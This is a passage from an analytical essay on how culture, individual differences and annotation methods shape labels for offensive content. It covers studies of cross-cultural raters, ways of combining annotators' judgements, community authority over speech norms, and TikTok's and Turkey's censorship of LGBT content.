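The two exceptions have plausible explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters belonged to a single zone. DIVE's raters were born in 50 countries but lived in Britain or the United States. Their zone predicted their ratings until the model included ethnicity, which probably carries much of the same information.

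Only D3, the largest dataset, gave clear evidence that culture changes the effect of other traits. On a five-point scale, women in the English-speaking zone rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did, while women in the Confucian zone, which includes China and Japan, rated them 0.28 points less offensive than men did. Adding women to a panel could therefore make its labels stricter in one zone and more lenient in the other.

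### A comment about the Catholic Church

An average can hide sharp disagreement about particular posts. Saakyan and colleagues therefore looked for culturally sensitive items, meaning those that raters from exactly one cultural group would probably judge unsafe while the other groups judged them safe. They used four broad groups, one for each corner of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

One comment in D3 begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many decades the Roman Catholic Church will take to "wise up". None of eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all five raters from traditional, self-expression countries did. The calculation for this comment goes as follows:

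1. Start with a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of a group, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely to find the comment unsafe.
2. Update on the votes. After 0 votes out of 8, the probability that a majority of the secular group would call it unsafe is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.
3. Do the same for the traditional group. After 5 votes out of 5, the probability is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984.
4. Multiply the probability that the traditional group says "unsafe" by the probability that the secular group says "safe". With just these two groups, the score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98.

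An item counts as culturally sensitive if its score is above 0.5 for exactly one group. A group qualifies only if it has at least three votes and its raters include more than one gender and more than one age group. In DIVE and Severity, the raters must also include more than one ethnicity.

Less traditional raters are sometimes the ones who object. A post in CREHate congratulated Uganda for "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular countries that prioritize self-expression called it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries that prioritize survival.

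Saakyan and colleagues could compute these rates for six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality (9 usable items) | 11.1% | 0% |
| D3 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Severity | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Average | 10.5% | 3.4% |

The 3% figure is probably safer to cite than the more quotable 10%, because small groups can disagree by chance. If every rater in the world had the same 50% chance of flagging a post, and two groups of three rated it, the method would call the post culturally sensitive about 22% of the time at a cut-off of 0.5 and about 3% of the time at 0.7. These rates can't simply be subtracted from the results, because real posts are rarely so evenly balanced and many groups were larger. Shuffling the raters among the groups and counting again would show how much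 of the 10% is due to chance.

Other choices also affect the rate. In several datasets, any rating above "completely safe" counted as unsafe, so a mild reservation counted as much as outrage. Half of D3's comments were chosen to be ambiguous, so a sample of ordinary posts would probably contain fewer sensitive items. But the definition also leaves out some cultural disagreements, such as a post that two groups condemn and two accept.

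Saakyan and colleagues call these items false negatives because a panel without the objecting group would mark them safe. They are false negatives only by that group's standard, and the researchers warn that always siding with whoever objects could lead to censorship.

### Care, purity and 21 countries

D3 comes from an earlier study by Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, so the two papers' findings about it are not independent. Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 35 English social media comments, plus five harmless ones to check that they were paying attention.

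Average scores differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Raters from Arab countries gave the highest scores, averaging 1.19, followed by those from Latin America at 1.13. The lowest average was 0.80, for both Oceania and the Sinosphere, the study's name for a group of East Asian countries and Vietnam. The differences remained after controlling separately for age, gender and social status.

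Half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, while the others relied on their own idea of it. The definition reduced the differences between regions but left most of them. This suggests that a clear written policy may not make annotators interchangeable, although the definition was only a sentence long and a detailed policy with examples might do more.

The raters also filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of these, care (avoiding physical and emotional harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), partly explained the regional differences. Regions differed in how much their people valued each, and people who placed more value on them generally found more comments offensive. Statisticians call this mediation. It does not prove that a concern for purity *causes* offence, because the study measured both at roughly the same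 time, and in the Sinosphere the relationship ran the other way.

The study found clearer evidence that a person's own values affect their ratings than that their country's values do. Someone whose care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of the country's average care score was larger, at 0.27, but not statistically significant. With only 21 countries, the study could easily have missed a real country effect.

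The results also suggest that a tool made by an American company does not necessarily reflect American annotators' judgments. Critics complain that Google's Perspective applies an American scale, but its scores agreed most with the majority views of Latin American and Arab raters, and least with those of raters from the Sinosphere and Oceania. Davani and colleagues suggest that companies recruit many of their annotators from poorer countries, which could explain the pattern. The pattern concerns English comments, so the Kenyan examples of "dawg" and "fat" could still be right.

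### Disagreement within one country

Americans disagree a lot among themselves about what is harmful. For *PLURIHARMS* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. Many of the requests were borderline, such as one asking which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm.

The content of the request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Race and how important religion was to the rater did not predict ratings on their own.

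Yet the individual differences were partly consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted a person's ratings of 50 requests with an average error of 19.5 points when given that person's ratings of the other 100, compared with 25.6 points when given the whole group's average ratings instead. Some of this gain may come from learning that a person tends to give high or low scores. Even so, people evidently have fairly stable standards that their age, politics and schooling do little to predict.

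*Who and What?* (2026) found a similar pattern in POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness ratings. No annotator characteristic had an effect of its own once the analysis accounted for some people being stricter than others. However, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked people in five countries to choose between following a local custom and a personal preference, for instance when a guest would rather not remove their shoes. Participants agreed with each other least when they judged situations in their own country, probably because people who live with a custom also know when their neighbours ignore it, while outsiders know only the rule.

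### Is culture or the individual more important?

In Davani and colleagues' analysis, individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. In Saakyan and colleagues' model of the same data, the individual share was about 22%, still far larger than the share for culture. Nationality therefore helps little in predicting what a particular person will find offensive, and information about that person is more useful.

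*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the World Values Survey to compare how much groups' answers differ by country, gender, age, education and income. Its effect sizes imply that two countries differed more than two groups defined by one of the other traits in roughly 82% to 92% of comparisons. Respondents answered questions about values rather than rating posts, but the results support grouping people first by country rather than by age or income.

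Most classifiers learn from the combined labels of many people, which makes group differences more important than their share of the variance suggests. In D3, after adjusting for differences between the comments, raters in the African-Islamic zone scored comments about 0.49 points higher than those in the Confucian zone. Two random people from the same zone would typically differ in strictness by about 0.7 points, so the cultural gap is easy to miss among individuals. But with 100 people from each zone, most individual differences would average out. Random selection of raters would typically change the gap by only about 0.1 points, and the two panels would almost certainly label some borderline comments differently.

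Cultural differences matter a good deal when an operator chooses whose ratings to average, but differences between individuals matter more when it applies the average to a particular user. Replacing a Californian panel with a Bangladeshi one could change how a classifier treats "black diamond", but members of Shafiq's family would still disagree with each other. It would help to record that disagreement in the label instead of averaging it away. Measuring variance cannot settle the moral question of whether the group difference justifies separate local rules.

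### Language models as substitute raters

Collecting ratings from several cultures is expensive, so it would help if language models could provide them. Saakyan and colleagues trained two small models on human ratings and gave instructions to two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Each model predicted whether each of the four cultural groups would call an item unsafe. The models beat a program that always answers "unsafe" on two datasets, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four groups.

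The models in that study were small or cheap, but *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against the survey of 90 societies. All four underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies disapproved of a behaviour. For the typical scenario, the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

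The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little. But none of the models found the difference the survey had measured between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic. This is a problem for classifiers such as FanarGuard, whose builders relied on models to judge what fits Arab culture.

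When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second-closest match. The answers were not especially close to Americans' survey responses, so the models were defaulting to their own estimates of American norms.

The survey asked mostly students about everyday behaviour, not harmful speech. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates, so the choice of participants probably doesn't explain the errors. Stronger models released since may do better, but an operator should check their estimates against local people's answers before using them as a substitute.

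Saakyan and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which a model picks out items for people from several cultures to rate. After training on D3, Google's Gemma 3 could tell culturally sensitive items from ones that every group considered safe with an F1 score of 0.72, only slightly above the 0.67 achieved by calling every item sensitive. The ability also did not carry over well to other datasets, so a company would first have to collect diverse ratings, the expense it hoped to reduce by using the model.

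### Countries as substitutes for cultures

All these comparisons use countries, or groups of countries, as proxies for cultures. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises this because it hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within countries. One test set it discusses puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and another treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture".

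The four corners of the Inglehart–Welzel map are even cruder groupings. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that a single corner can include both Confucian and Orthodox European countries, even though these differ substantially. Disagreement within such a group then looks like disagreement between individuals, which makes culture seem less important than it is. The same thing happens within countries. A Chakma rater and a Bengali rater would both count as Bangladeshi, so the model would attribute any disagreement between them about a remark on the army to personal strictness or unexplained error. Davani and colleagues note that the label "Western" erases Aboriginal culture in Australia.

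A rater's country is also ambiguous for anyone who has moved. In PRISM, the zone where people were born predicted their ratings better than the zone where they lived. This suggests that people keep some of the standards they grew up with, so a platform that based its rules on a user's current location would hold some immigrants to standards they don't share.

Davani and colleagues accepted only raters who said they were fluent in English. Fluent English speakers who do online surveys in Cairo may have more in common with their counterparts in London than most Egyptians do, which would make the measured differences too small. Misunderstood slang could make them too large, because a difference in English would look like a difference in values.

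Chinese raters gave an average score below 0.6, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina all averaged above 1.2. This could reflect Chinese norms, but it could also reflect the particular set of raters, since more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, a much higher share than in the other countries. The regional differences remained when Davani and colleagues left China out.

D3 measures how people around the world react to English comments that earlier researchers collected to study toxicity, and this choice of comments may be its most serious limitation. The comments include no Bengali endearments, Kenyan election slang or Māori curses about cooking someone's head. Cultures probably disagree more about remarks like these than about the average English insult, but researchers could test this only by letting people in each place choose some of the comments.

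## Turning a normative source into labels

Even if people in each place chose the posts, someone would still have to decide what to ask about them. The same person can answer "Does this offend you?" and "Does this break our rule?" differently. Converting the answers into training data may then reduce a Jewish ruling that depends on seven conditions to the label "safe".

### Asking for an opinion or a ruling

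Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of labelling. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, so the labels resemble answers to an opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a given rule, whether or not they agree with it. Many dataset builders never chose between the two. When their annotators disagree, it is hard to tell whether they hold different values or one of them misread the rule.

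To show the difference, the team had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines to apply | 93.7% | 0.78 |
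| A short definition to apply | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition was no better than none. This fits the 21-country study, where a one-sentence definition left most regional differences in place. Detailed guidelines made people far more consistent, but annotators could agree just as closely when applying a bad rule, such as a ban on criticising the army.

Descriptive annotation suits a community standard that consists of what members find acceptable. Treaties, statutes, religious codes and written forum rules need prescriptive annotation by people who know the text. Some sources need both. In the 2011 case about "Dubul' ibhunu", Judge Lamont first asked how Afrikaners could reasonably hear the song, then applied the Equality Act. A builder following that judgment would have to survey Afrikaners, then give the results to whoever applies the Act.

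Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under a prescriptive scheme as a fault in either the annotators' work or the guidelines. That makes sense for a company policy, because the company can rewrite it, but it fits Jewish law badly. A follower of Kagan and a follower of Kook could label the same suspicion about Victor Hale's phones differently without either misreading anything.

### Reporting a fact and finding a violation

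Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking annotators only for facts produces harsher labels than asking them whether a rule was broken. A builder might ask only for facts to avoid hard judgements. For example, if a forum bans obscene language, annotators could mark the comments that contain it, and a program could label those comments as violations.

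Researchers invented four codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or texts and had two groups label them, with 20 people from each group labeling each item. One group reported which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any reported feature as a violation. The other group read the code and judged whether the item broke it.

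The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap remained when the researchers explained the setting, for instance by saying they wanted to know whether a comment was respectful. It probably isn't only because three questions give people three chances to say yes by mistake, since people who had read the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features.

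Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation. Models trained on the factual answers did not learn this restraint and wrongly flagged more items than models trained on direct judgements. This reduced accuracy about as much as throwing away at least half of the training data.

The effect was smallest for comments, the setting closest to content moderation. Labels differed significantly between the two methods for 3.5% of comments, compared with 37.8% of meals. The participants also had no stake in these invented rules. A Muslim deciding whether a neighbour committed backbiting might look harder for one of an-Nawawee's exceptions than someone who only ticks "mentions an absent person".

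The remedy is to ask annotators directly whether the item breaks the rule. Builders are tempted to skip this step because collecting new judgements for each use is more expensive than reusing existing labels. Annotators can still record the facts, as long as they know they are judging a violation. Whether they gave the verdict before or after the facts made no significant difference. The wording of the question matters even in prescriptive annotation, since Balagopalan and colleagues would class "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" as a factual question.

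### One post and ten annotators

Suppose three Chakmas and seven Bengalis judge the remark that people who want the army out of the Chittagong Hill Tracts "don't know anything". All three Chakmas and one Bengali call it harmful. Whether the remark is labeled harmful depends on the rule for combining their judgments.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe, by 6 to 4 |
| Soft label | 0.4 harmful |
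| Separate predictions | Harmful for the Chakmas (3 of 3), safe for the Bengalis (1 of 7) |
| Jury drawn half from each group | About 57% harmful |

**Majority vote** discards the Chakmas' objection. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that it can also make the labels inconsistent. If a different panel labels a second post containing the same phrase, its majority may reach the opposite decision, and the classifier has to learn from contradictory examples.

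**A soft label** is the share of annotators who chose each label. It shows how much annotators disagreed but not which ones objected, since the score would also be 0.4 if four Bengalis had objected and no Chakma had. The operator still has to choose a threshold, and this post would be labeled safe at 0.5 and harmful at 0.3.

**Separate predictions** keep each annotator's judgments distinct in the model's output. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a model that processes each text once but has a separate output for every annotator. Disagreement among the outputs matched disagreement among the annotators better than standard measures of model uncertainty did. When the outputs disagree, the operator can send the text to a human reviewer.

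Giving each person a separate output becomes impractical with thousands of annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups people by how often they agree with one another, which requires only anonymous ID numbers. In the example, the one Bengali who objected might end up in a group with the Chakmas. That could be an advantage, since ethnicity predicts individual opinions poorly, but the group's label would no longer be a Chakma standard.

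Both teams report that their methods match or beat training on majority labels, and Belay and colleagues report this across 40 datasets in 18 languages. But both teams scored their models mainly on how well the models predicted the majority's label. The results show that minority opinions can help a model predict that label, but a Chakma user gains nothing if the operator then applies it.

**Jury learning** makes the choice of voters explicit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let an operator decide how many seats each group gets. Their model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new post, draws many juries with the chosen composition and reports the result of the median jury. With half the seats for each group, the expected share of "harmful" votes on the army remark is

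0.5 × 3/3 + 0.5 × 1/7 ≈ 0.57.

This average is less decisive than it looks. With only ten people available, a balanced jury of six would contain all three Chakmas and three of the seven Bengalis. In three draws out of seven, the jury would include the Bengali who objected and vote 4–2 for "harmful". In the other four, it would split 3–3, so the median jury would be tied and the label would depend on the tie-breaking rule. In AfriHate, a hate speech dataset that Belay and colleagues used, ties between "hate" and another label were labeled "hate" in five languages.

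The division of seats on the panel matters even more. The expected share of "harmful" votes exceeds half only when Chakmas hold more than about 42% of the seats. They made up 30% of the original panel and are a far smaller share of Bangladesh's population. No formula can determine the right share, but the operator who chooses it can at least explain the choice.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The jurors' predicted votes were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary classifier. Most people in the dataset had rated only about 20 comments, which isn't much evidence of how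 they would vote on a new one. An operator can include only groups that are already in the data, so a jury drawn from an American dataset would have no Chakma members.

### What the targeted group's labels add

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, tested how much it helps to ask the people a post is about. They collected 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people, Jews and women. Three raters from the group and three from outside it judged each post. In about 4,300 cases, the post came with an earlier comment and a reply written by GPT-4o.

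The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders were more often the stricter ones. Asian raters accepted "All asians love kung fu movies" in a friendly conversation, but outsiders called it toxic. When another post recommended stopping "them" from ever entering the country, Asian raters called it toxic and outsiders did not. That post contains no insult, and a reader has to recognise who "them" refers to.

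Suvarna and colleagues asked everyone whether a post would be toxic *to the target group*. Members of that group could answer from experience, but outsiders had to guess how members would react. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects wrong guesses rather than different values.

Seeing the conversation around a post helped outsiders recognize harm to some groups but made them miss more harm to others. The share of posts about Asians in which outsiders missed harm that Asian raters saw fell from about 20% to about 8% with context, but the average share across all eight groups rose from about 11% to 14%. With context, labels more often changed from safe to toxic for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and from toxic to safe for posts about the other groups.

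The team then trained a small Llama model, LlamaCitizen, on the targeted groups' labels. The scores below are the percentages of test posts on which each classifier agreed with those groups' labels.

| Classifier | All test posts | Posts with context |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaCitizen | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 69.7 | 65.2 |
| Llama before this training | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 63.6 | 61.1 |
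| Google's Perspective | 58.6 | 57.3 |

The gain over existing tools is substantial, but most of it did not depend on whose labels the model learned from. A version trained only on outsiders' labels reached 72.3%. A version trained on the majority vote of all six raters reached 74.9%, making about two more errors than LlamaCitizen on the 669 test posts. Training on the votes of a panel split equally between the targeted group and outsiders therefore worked about as well as training on the targeted group's labels alone.

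The result may not carry over to ordinary moderation because a language model wrote the original posts for an earlier dataset, all the raters lived in the United States, and the label treated as correct for each post came from only three people. Suvarna and colleagues also acknowledge that one score for a whole group hides the range of opinion within it.

### Thirteen fact-checkers and three categories

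Raters in a survey see what a researcher shows them. In the AI4Dignity project, 13 independent fact-checkers from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected posts themselves, and several belonged to groups that such posts attack. They also helped to design the labels, which Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022), in *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, define as follows:

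- **Derogatory** speech is uncivil about a group or an institution such as the government. It may need some moderation but generally not removal.
- **Exclusionary** speech calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group. It usually needs removal.
- **Dangerous** speech has a reasonable chance of triggering harm. It must call for harm, come from an influential speaker, reach an audience with fears or grievances to exploit, target a historically disadvantaged group and have an effective means of spreading.

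The fact-checkers sorted 20,297 passages, with very different results in each country.

| Country | Derogatory | Exclusionary | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 93.4% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Germany | 52.9% | 46.8% | 0.3% |
| India | 44.4% | 28.4% | 27.2% |
| Kenya | 65.4% | 19.8% | 14.8% |

Maronikolakis and colleagues attribute the very low German figure for dangerous speech to Germany's stricter regulation. A companion report, *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and colleagues, 2022), suggests another explanation. The definition of dangerous speech required an influential speaker, but to protect privacy, the project had told fact-checkers not to record who posted anything. A German fact-checker asked how the team could call a post dangerous "when we are not too sure about the sender". The German team may have found so little dangerous speech because it took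 the definition literally.

When a second fact-checker from the same country saw only the text, the two agreed on 78% of derogatory passages, 40% of exclusionary ones and 19% of dangerous ones. Every passage was already extreme, so no easy, harmless cases raised these figures, but they are still too low to support automatic removal. Among passages that one fact-checker had put in a category for removal, the second agreed only 46% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with Udupa and colleagues' claim that people agreed quite easily on which kinds of speech to remove.

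Some of the labelling problems came from the categories. The scheme let labellers mark politicians as targets only of derogatory speech, so that people could criticise the powerful. A Kenyan fact-checker objected that an attack on a politician is also an attack on the ethnic group the politician represents. Two Kenyans disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin were minorities, since both groups are large and powerful but other groups often unite against them. The project added "large ethnic groups" to the list of targets, and the Kenyan team relabelled more than half of its passages.

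Other difficulties came from hints and coded language. A Brazilian fact-checker described a hoax about a transgender education official. He said its writers never state that such people should die, only that this is the kind of person who will look after our children. In India, one fact-checker took the Hindi phrase "ke naam par" ("in the name of") for harmless patriotism. Another explained that people also use it to mock the scheduled castes, groups at the bottom of the caste system, for taking reserved jobs and university places. Without that explanation, one of the two labels would look like a mistake, and a reader would not know what the first fact-checker had missed.

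The researchers sometimes ruled on hard cases. An Indian fact-checker asked whether attacks on a right-wing group counted as exclusionary in Kerala, where the group is a minority. The researchers replied that being outnumbered in one region did not entitle the group to protection. Later annotators could follow that ruling only if someone wrote it down.

### What a ruling contains besides a label

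A legal tradition needs a way to keep such rulings. The table shows what a mosque's forum might record about the post warning neighbours not to buy from Victor Hale, who sold a used phone as new. The entries are illustrative, and a real scholar might decide differently.

| Part of the ruling | Possible entry | Format that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Permitted, and required if a neighbour is about to buy | A scale with more than two labels |
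| Rule and exception | Backbiting is forbidden, but people may warn others | A reference to the guideline applied |
| Reason | Other buyers could lose money | A written explanation |
| Precedent | The Prophet's warning about two suitors | A link to an earlier decision |
| Unknown fact | Whether the writer runs a rival stall | A free-text field |
| Decider | A named scholar, with a colleague dissenting | Separate labels with annotator IDs |

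Most of these formats already exist. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, which ordinary labelling leaves out. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a common file format that keeps each annotator's ID and label alongside the soft label. Two of its four datasets also contain a written explanation for every label. For one of these, which concerns whether a statement follows from a text, annotators later judged whether each explanation was valid. Scholars could use the same procedure to distinguish a colleague's mistake from a real difference between schools. The datasets describe annotators by traits such as age, gender and nationality, so a builder would have to add a field for the training or office that qualifies someone to decide.

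A classifier can also use rules and precedents directly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on posts from the social network Bluesky, giving them either written rules, as in civil law, or earlier decisions, as in common law. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 60 with rules and 59 with precedents. Only 27 of those posts were harmful, so the study can't rule out a modest difference. Using precedents made the model about three times as expensive to run.

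When the written rules included detailed definitions and exceptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and agreed more closely with human judgements. Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to cite the rules behind their decisions. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. The cited rules may not be what caused a model's decision, but they give a human reviewer a specific point to settle.

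A religious or Indigenous tradition would be harder to write down than a company policy like Bluesky's. Keeping full records is also slow. ModelCitizens could collect 40,000 ratings because each took little time, but few elders or scholars could write reasons for even a thousand posts. These experts could decide a few hundred doubtful cases and leave the routine ones to annotators who follow those decisions. A community that reads stories as law might also prefer to keep the story with each ruling, so that a later reader can draw a different principle from it.

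Precedents also need a date and a status. An operator who had stored Lamont's full ruling on "Dubul' ibhunu" could have marked it as superseded in 2022, whereas an operator who had kept only the label "harmful" would have had to find every example that relied on the ruling and then retrain the classifier.

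## Who may speak for a community, and what limits its norms

South African law specifies which court's ruling prevails when two conflict, but most communities have no similar rule for disagreements among elders, activists and annotators. Some people also doubt that a community should set the standard at all.

### From difference to authority

The usual argument for local standards goes roughly like this:

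1. Communities judge the harm of speech differently.
2. No standard of harm is neutral between their judgements.
3. Therefore each community's own standard should govern its speech.

The first premise is true, though the differences are modest. The second is plausible, since even human rights law isn't neutral on blasphemy. But the conclusion doesn't follow. If no standard is neutral, neither is the community's own, which favours some members over others. The same premises could support giving every user a personal standard, since individuals differ far more than countries do in what they find offensive. The conclusion is also itself a rule for everyone, so nobody can defend it by claiming that no rule holds everywhere.

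The argument also needs a reason why a community has a better claim to decide than a company, a government or each user. Defenders usually appeal to self-government, knowledge of the context or redress for colonial rule.

Self-government means that the people who live under a rule should make it. *Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) and Indigenous Data Sovereignty Guide* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026), written for Wikimedia Australia, describes Indigenous self-determination as a people's right to decide matters that affect it according to its own laws and priorities. Self-government gives a community authority over members who had a say in the rule, but much less over outsiders or members it shut out of making the rule.

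Local people also know things that outsiders don't. Rose Barrowcliffe, a Butchulla researcher quoted in *Report calls for AI road map* (Barrowcliffe and Ham, 2025), objects to "technologists who are sitting in San Francisco or Sydney" deciding what would be good for Indigenous communities. But knowledge is a better reason to consult people than to give them the final decision. A Kenyan can explain election slang such as "madoadoa" to a company without deciding which posts the company deletes.

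Redress is the strongest reason to give authority to Indigenous peoples, whose law colonial governments suppressed. Barrowcliffe says the lack of a treaty in Australia weakens Indigenous peoples' ability to assert rights over their data. But redress can't justify giving the Turkish or Thai government control over speech, since neither country was a European colony. It also doesn't settle who within a people should get the authority back. For example, senior men described African custom to the colonial officials who recorded it, so restoring the recorded version could also restore those men's advantage.

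### Elders, courts, councils, activists and annotators

Every choice of spokesperson favours someone.

| Who decides | Main strength | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Elders | They know the tradition and how people applied it | Women and younger members, if most elders are men |
| Courts | They give reasons, and people can appeal | People who can't afford a case or don't trust the state |
| Elected bodies | Voters can replace them | Groups that always lose the vote |
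| Activists | They have often met the harm themselves | Members who disagree but aren't organised |
| Paid annotators | They can label thousands of posts | People whose experience the annotators don't share |

The Tamil gig workers who might rate "you are my sweetheart" as harmless are an example of the last row. Asking elders might not help the women who receive such messages. A philosophical chapter on *Multiculturalism* notes that the elite who define a minority's culture are usually its older men.

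Janke and colleagues explain that the meaning of "elder" also varies between Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, though it generally refers to someone who has earned deep respect. A person can hold rights in a story on behalf of a family without being an elder. Some knowledge is men's business and some is women's, so a panel of male elders would have no authority over part of the law.

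Janke and colleagues recommend that anyone unsure whom to ask go through established bodies, such as land councils and language centres, rather than cold-calling families or elders. This spares small communities the burden of a stream of requests from strangers. However, dissenters seldom run these bodies, so someone who follows the advice may never hear their views.

Correction by a higher court, which makes courts look like a tidier choice, has largely failed in Turkey. Article 8/A of the country's internet law lets the authorities block content on grounds such as national security and public order. The Constitutional Court has repeatedly limited the article to content that is an obvious violation and a clear threat to public order. According to İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression group, the lower criminal judges did not apply that test in any of their 1,388 decisions between 2020 and the end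 of 2025. A developer building a classifier on "Turkish law" would therefore have to choose between the Constitutional Court's version and the one the lower judges enforce.

No choice of spokesperson removes this problem, but an operator can reduce it by showing a draft rule to the people most likely to lose from it. For a rule about compliments, the operator would consult the women who receive them.

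### TikTok's rules for Turkey

In 2019 *The Guardian* reported on leaked TikTok rules for moderators, including a section on homosexuality in Turkey. The section banned videos of same-sex couples holding hands, touching or kissing, as well as news about gay groups and support for gay rights. Homosexuality has not been a crime in Turkey since the mid-19th century, according to Middle East Eye, and much of the section went well beyond what the law required. TikTok said it had stopped using the rules that May, Out reported. The leaked rules don't show how many videos moderators removed.

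In *Harmonizing Global Voices*, a version of their paper on models trained on local news, Chan, Redondo García and colleagues (2023) suggest that TikTok may have believed it was adapting to local norms to keep users safe. That reading is generous but possible. TikTok also admitted limiting the reach of LGBTQ, disabled and overweight users, and said it had wanted to protect them from bullying. Such a policy makes the victims less visible without stopping the bullies from posting.

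A survey might well have supported some of TikTok's rules, since many Turks disapprove of homosexuality. But what the majority thinks of gay couples doesn't settle whether a gay couple in Izmir may hold hands in a video. The couple are Turks too, and TikTok treated what was at most their critics' view as the local norm.

TikTok's restrictions also affected users in other countries. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, tested hashtags in August 2020 for its report *TikTok and WeChat*. Videos tagged with the Russian word for "gay" had more than 130 million views, but a search for the word returned a blank page. Words for "gay" and "transgender" in Arabic were also unsearchable, even for Arabic speakers in countries where homosexuality is legal. A more casual Arabic word for "gay" worked normally, so TikTok was probably blocking a list of words rather than applying a considered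 standard. According to the BBC's *TikTok admits restricting some LGBT hashtags*, TikTok said it had restricted some terms to comply with local laws, others because people mostly used them to look for pornography, and a few by mistake.

By 2026 the Turkish state itself was demanding removals. A court ordered a block on T24, an independent news site, over 118 items that the authorities considered "LGBT propaganda", according to Reuters' *Turkish court orders access ban on popular news portal over 'LGBTQ+ propaganda'* (2026). The order was part of an investigation in which the authorities had jailed dozens of people that month. The government says the investigation protects children and family values.

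According to the Turkey Litigation Support Project's *Internet Censorship in Türkiye Must End and Platforms Must Stop Enabling It*, protecting children is a legitimate aim, but the court did not explain why it had to block an entire news site. The statement also says that in September alone the authorities ordered at least 1,270 X accounts blocked, and that X hid at least 90% of them from users in Turkey. By the end of November the total had reached 4,947, according to Bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026). Not all of these cases concerned sexuality; some accounts had posted about a climate summit or a financial scandal. The government cites public safety. Twenty-one organisations have asked the platforms not to comply, according to Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026).

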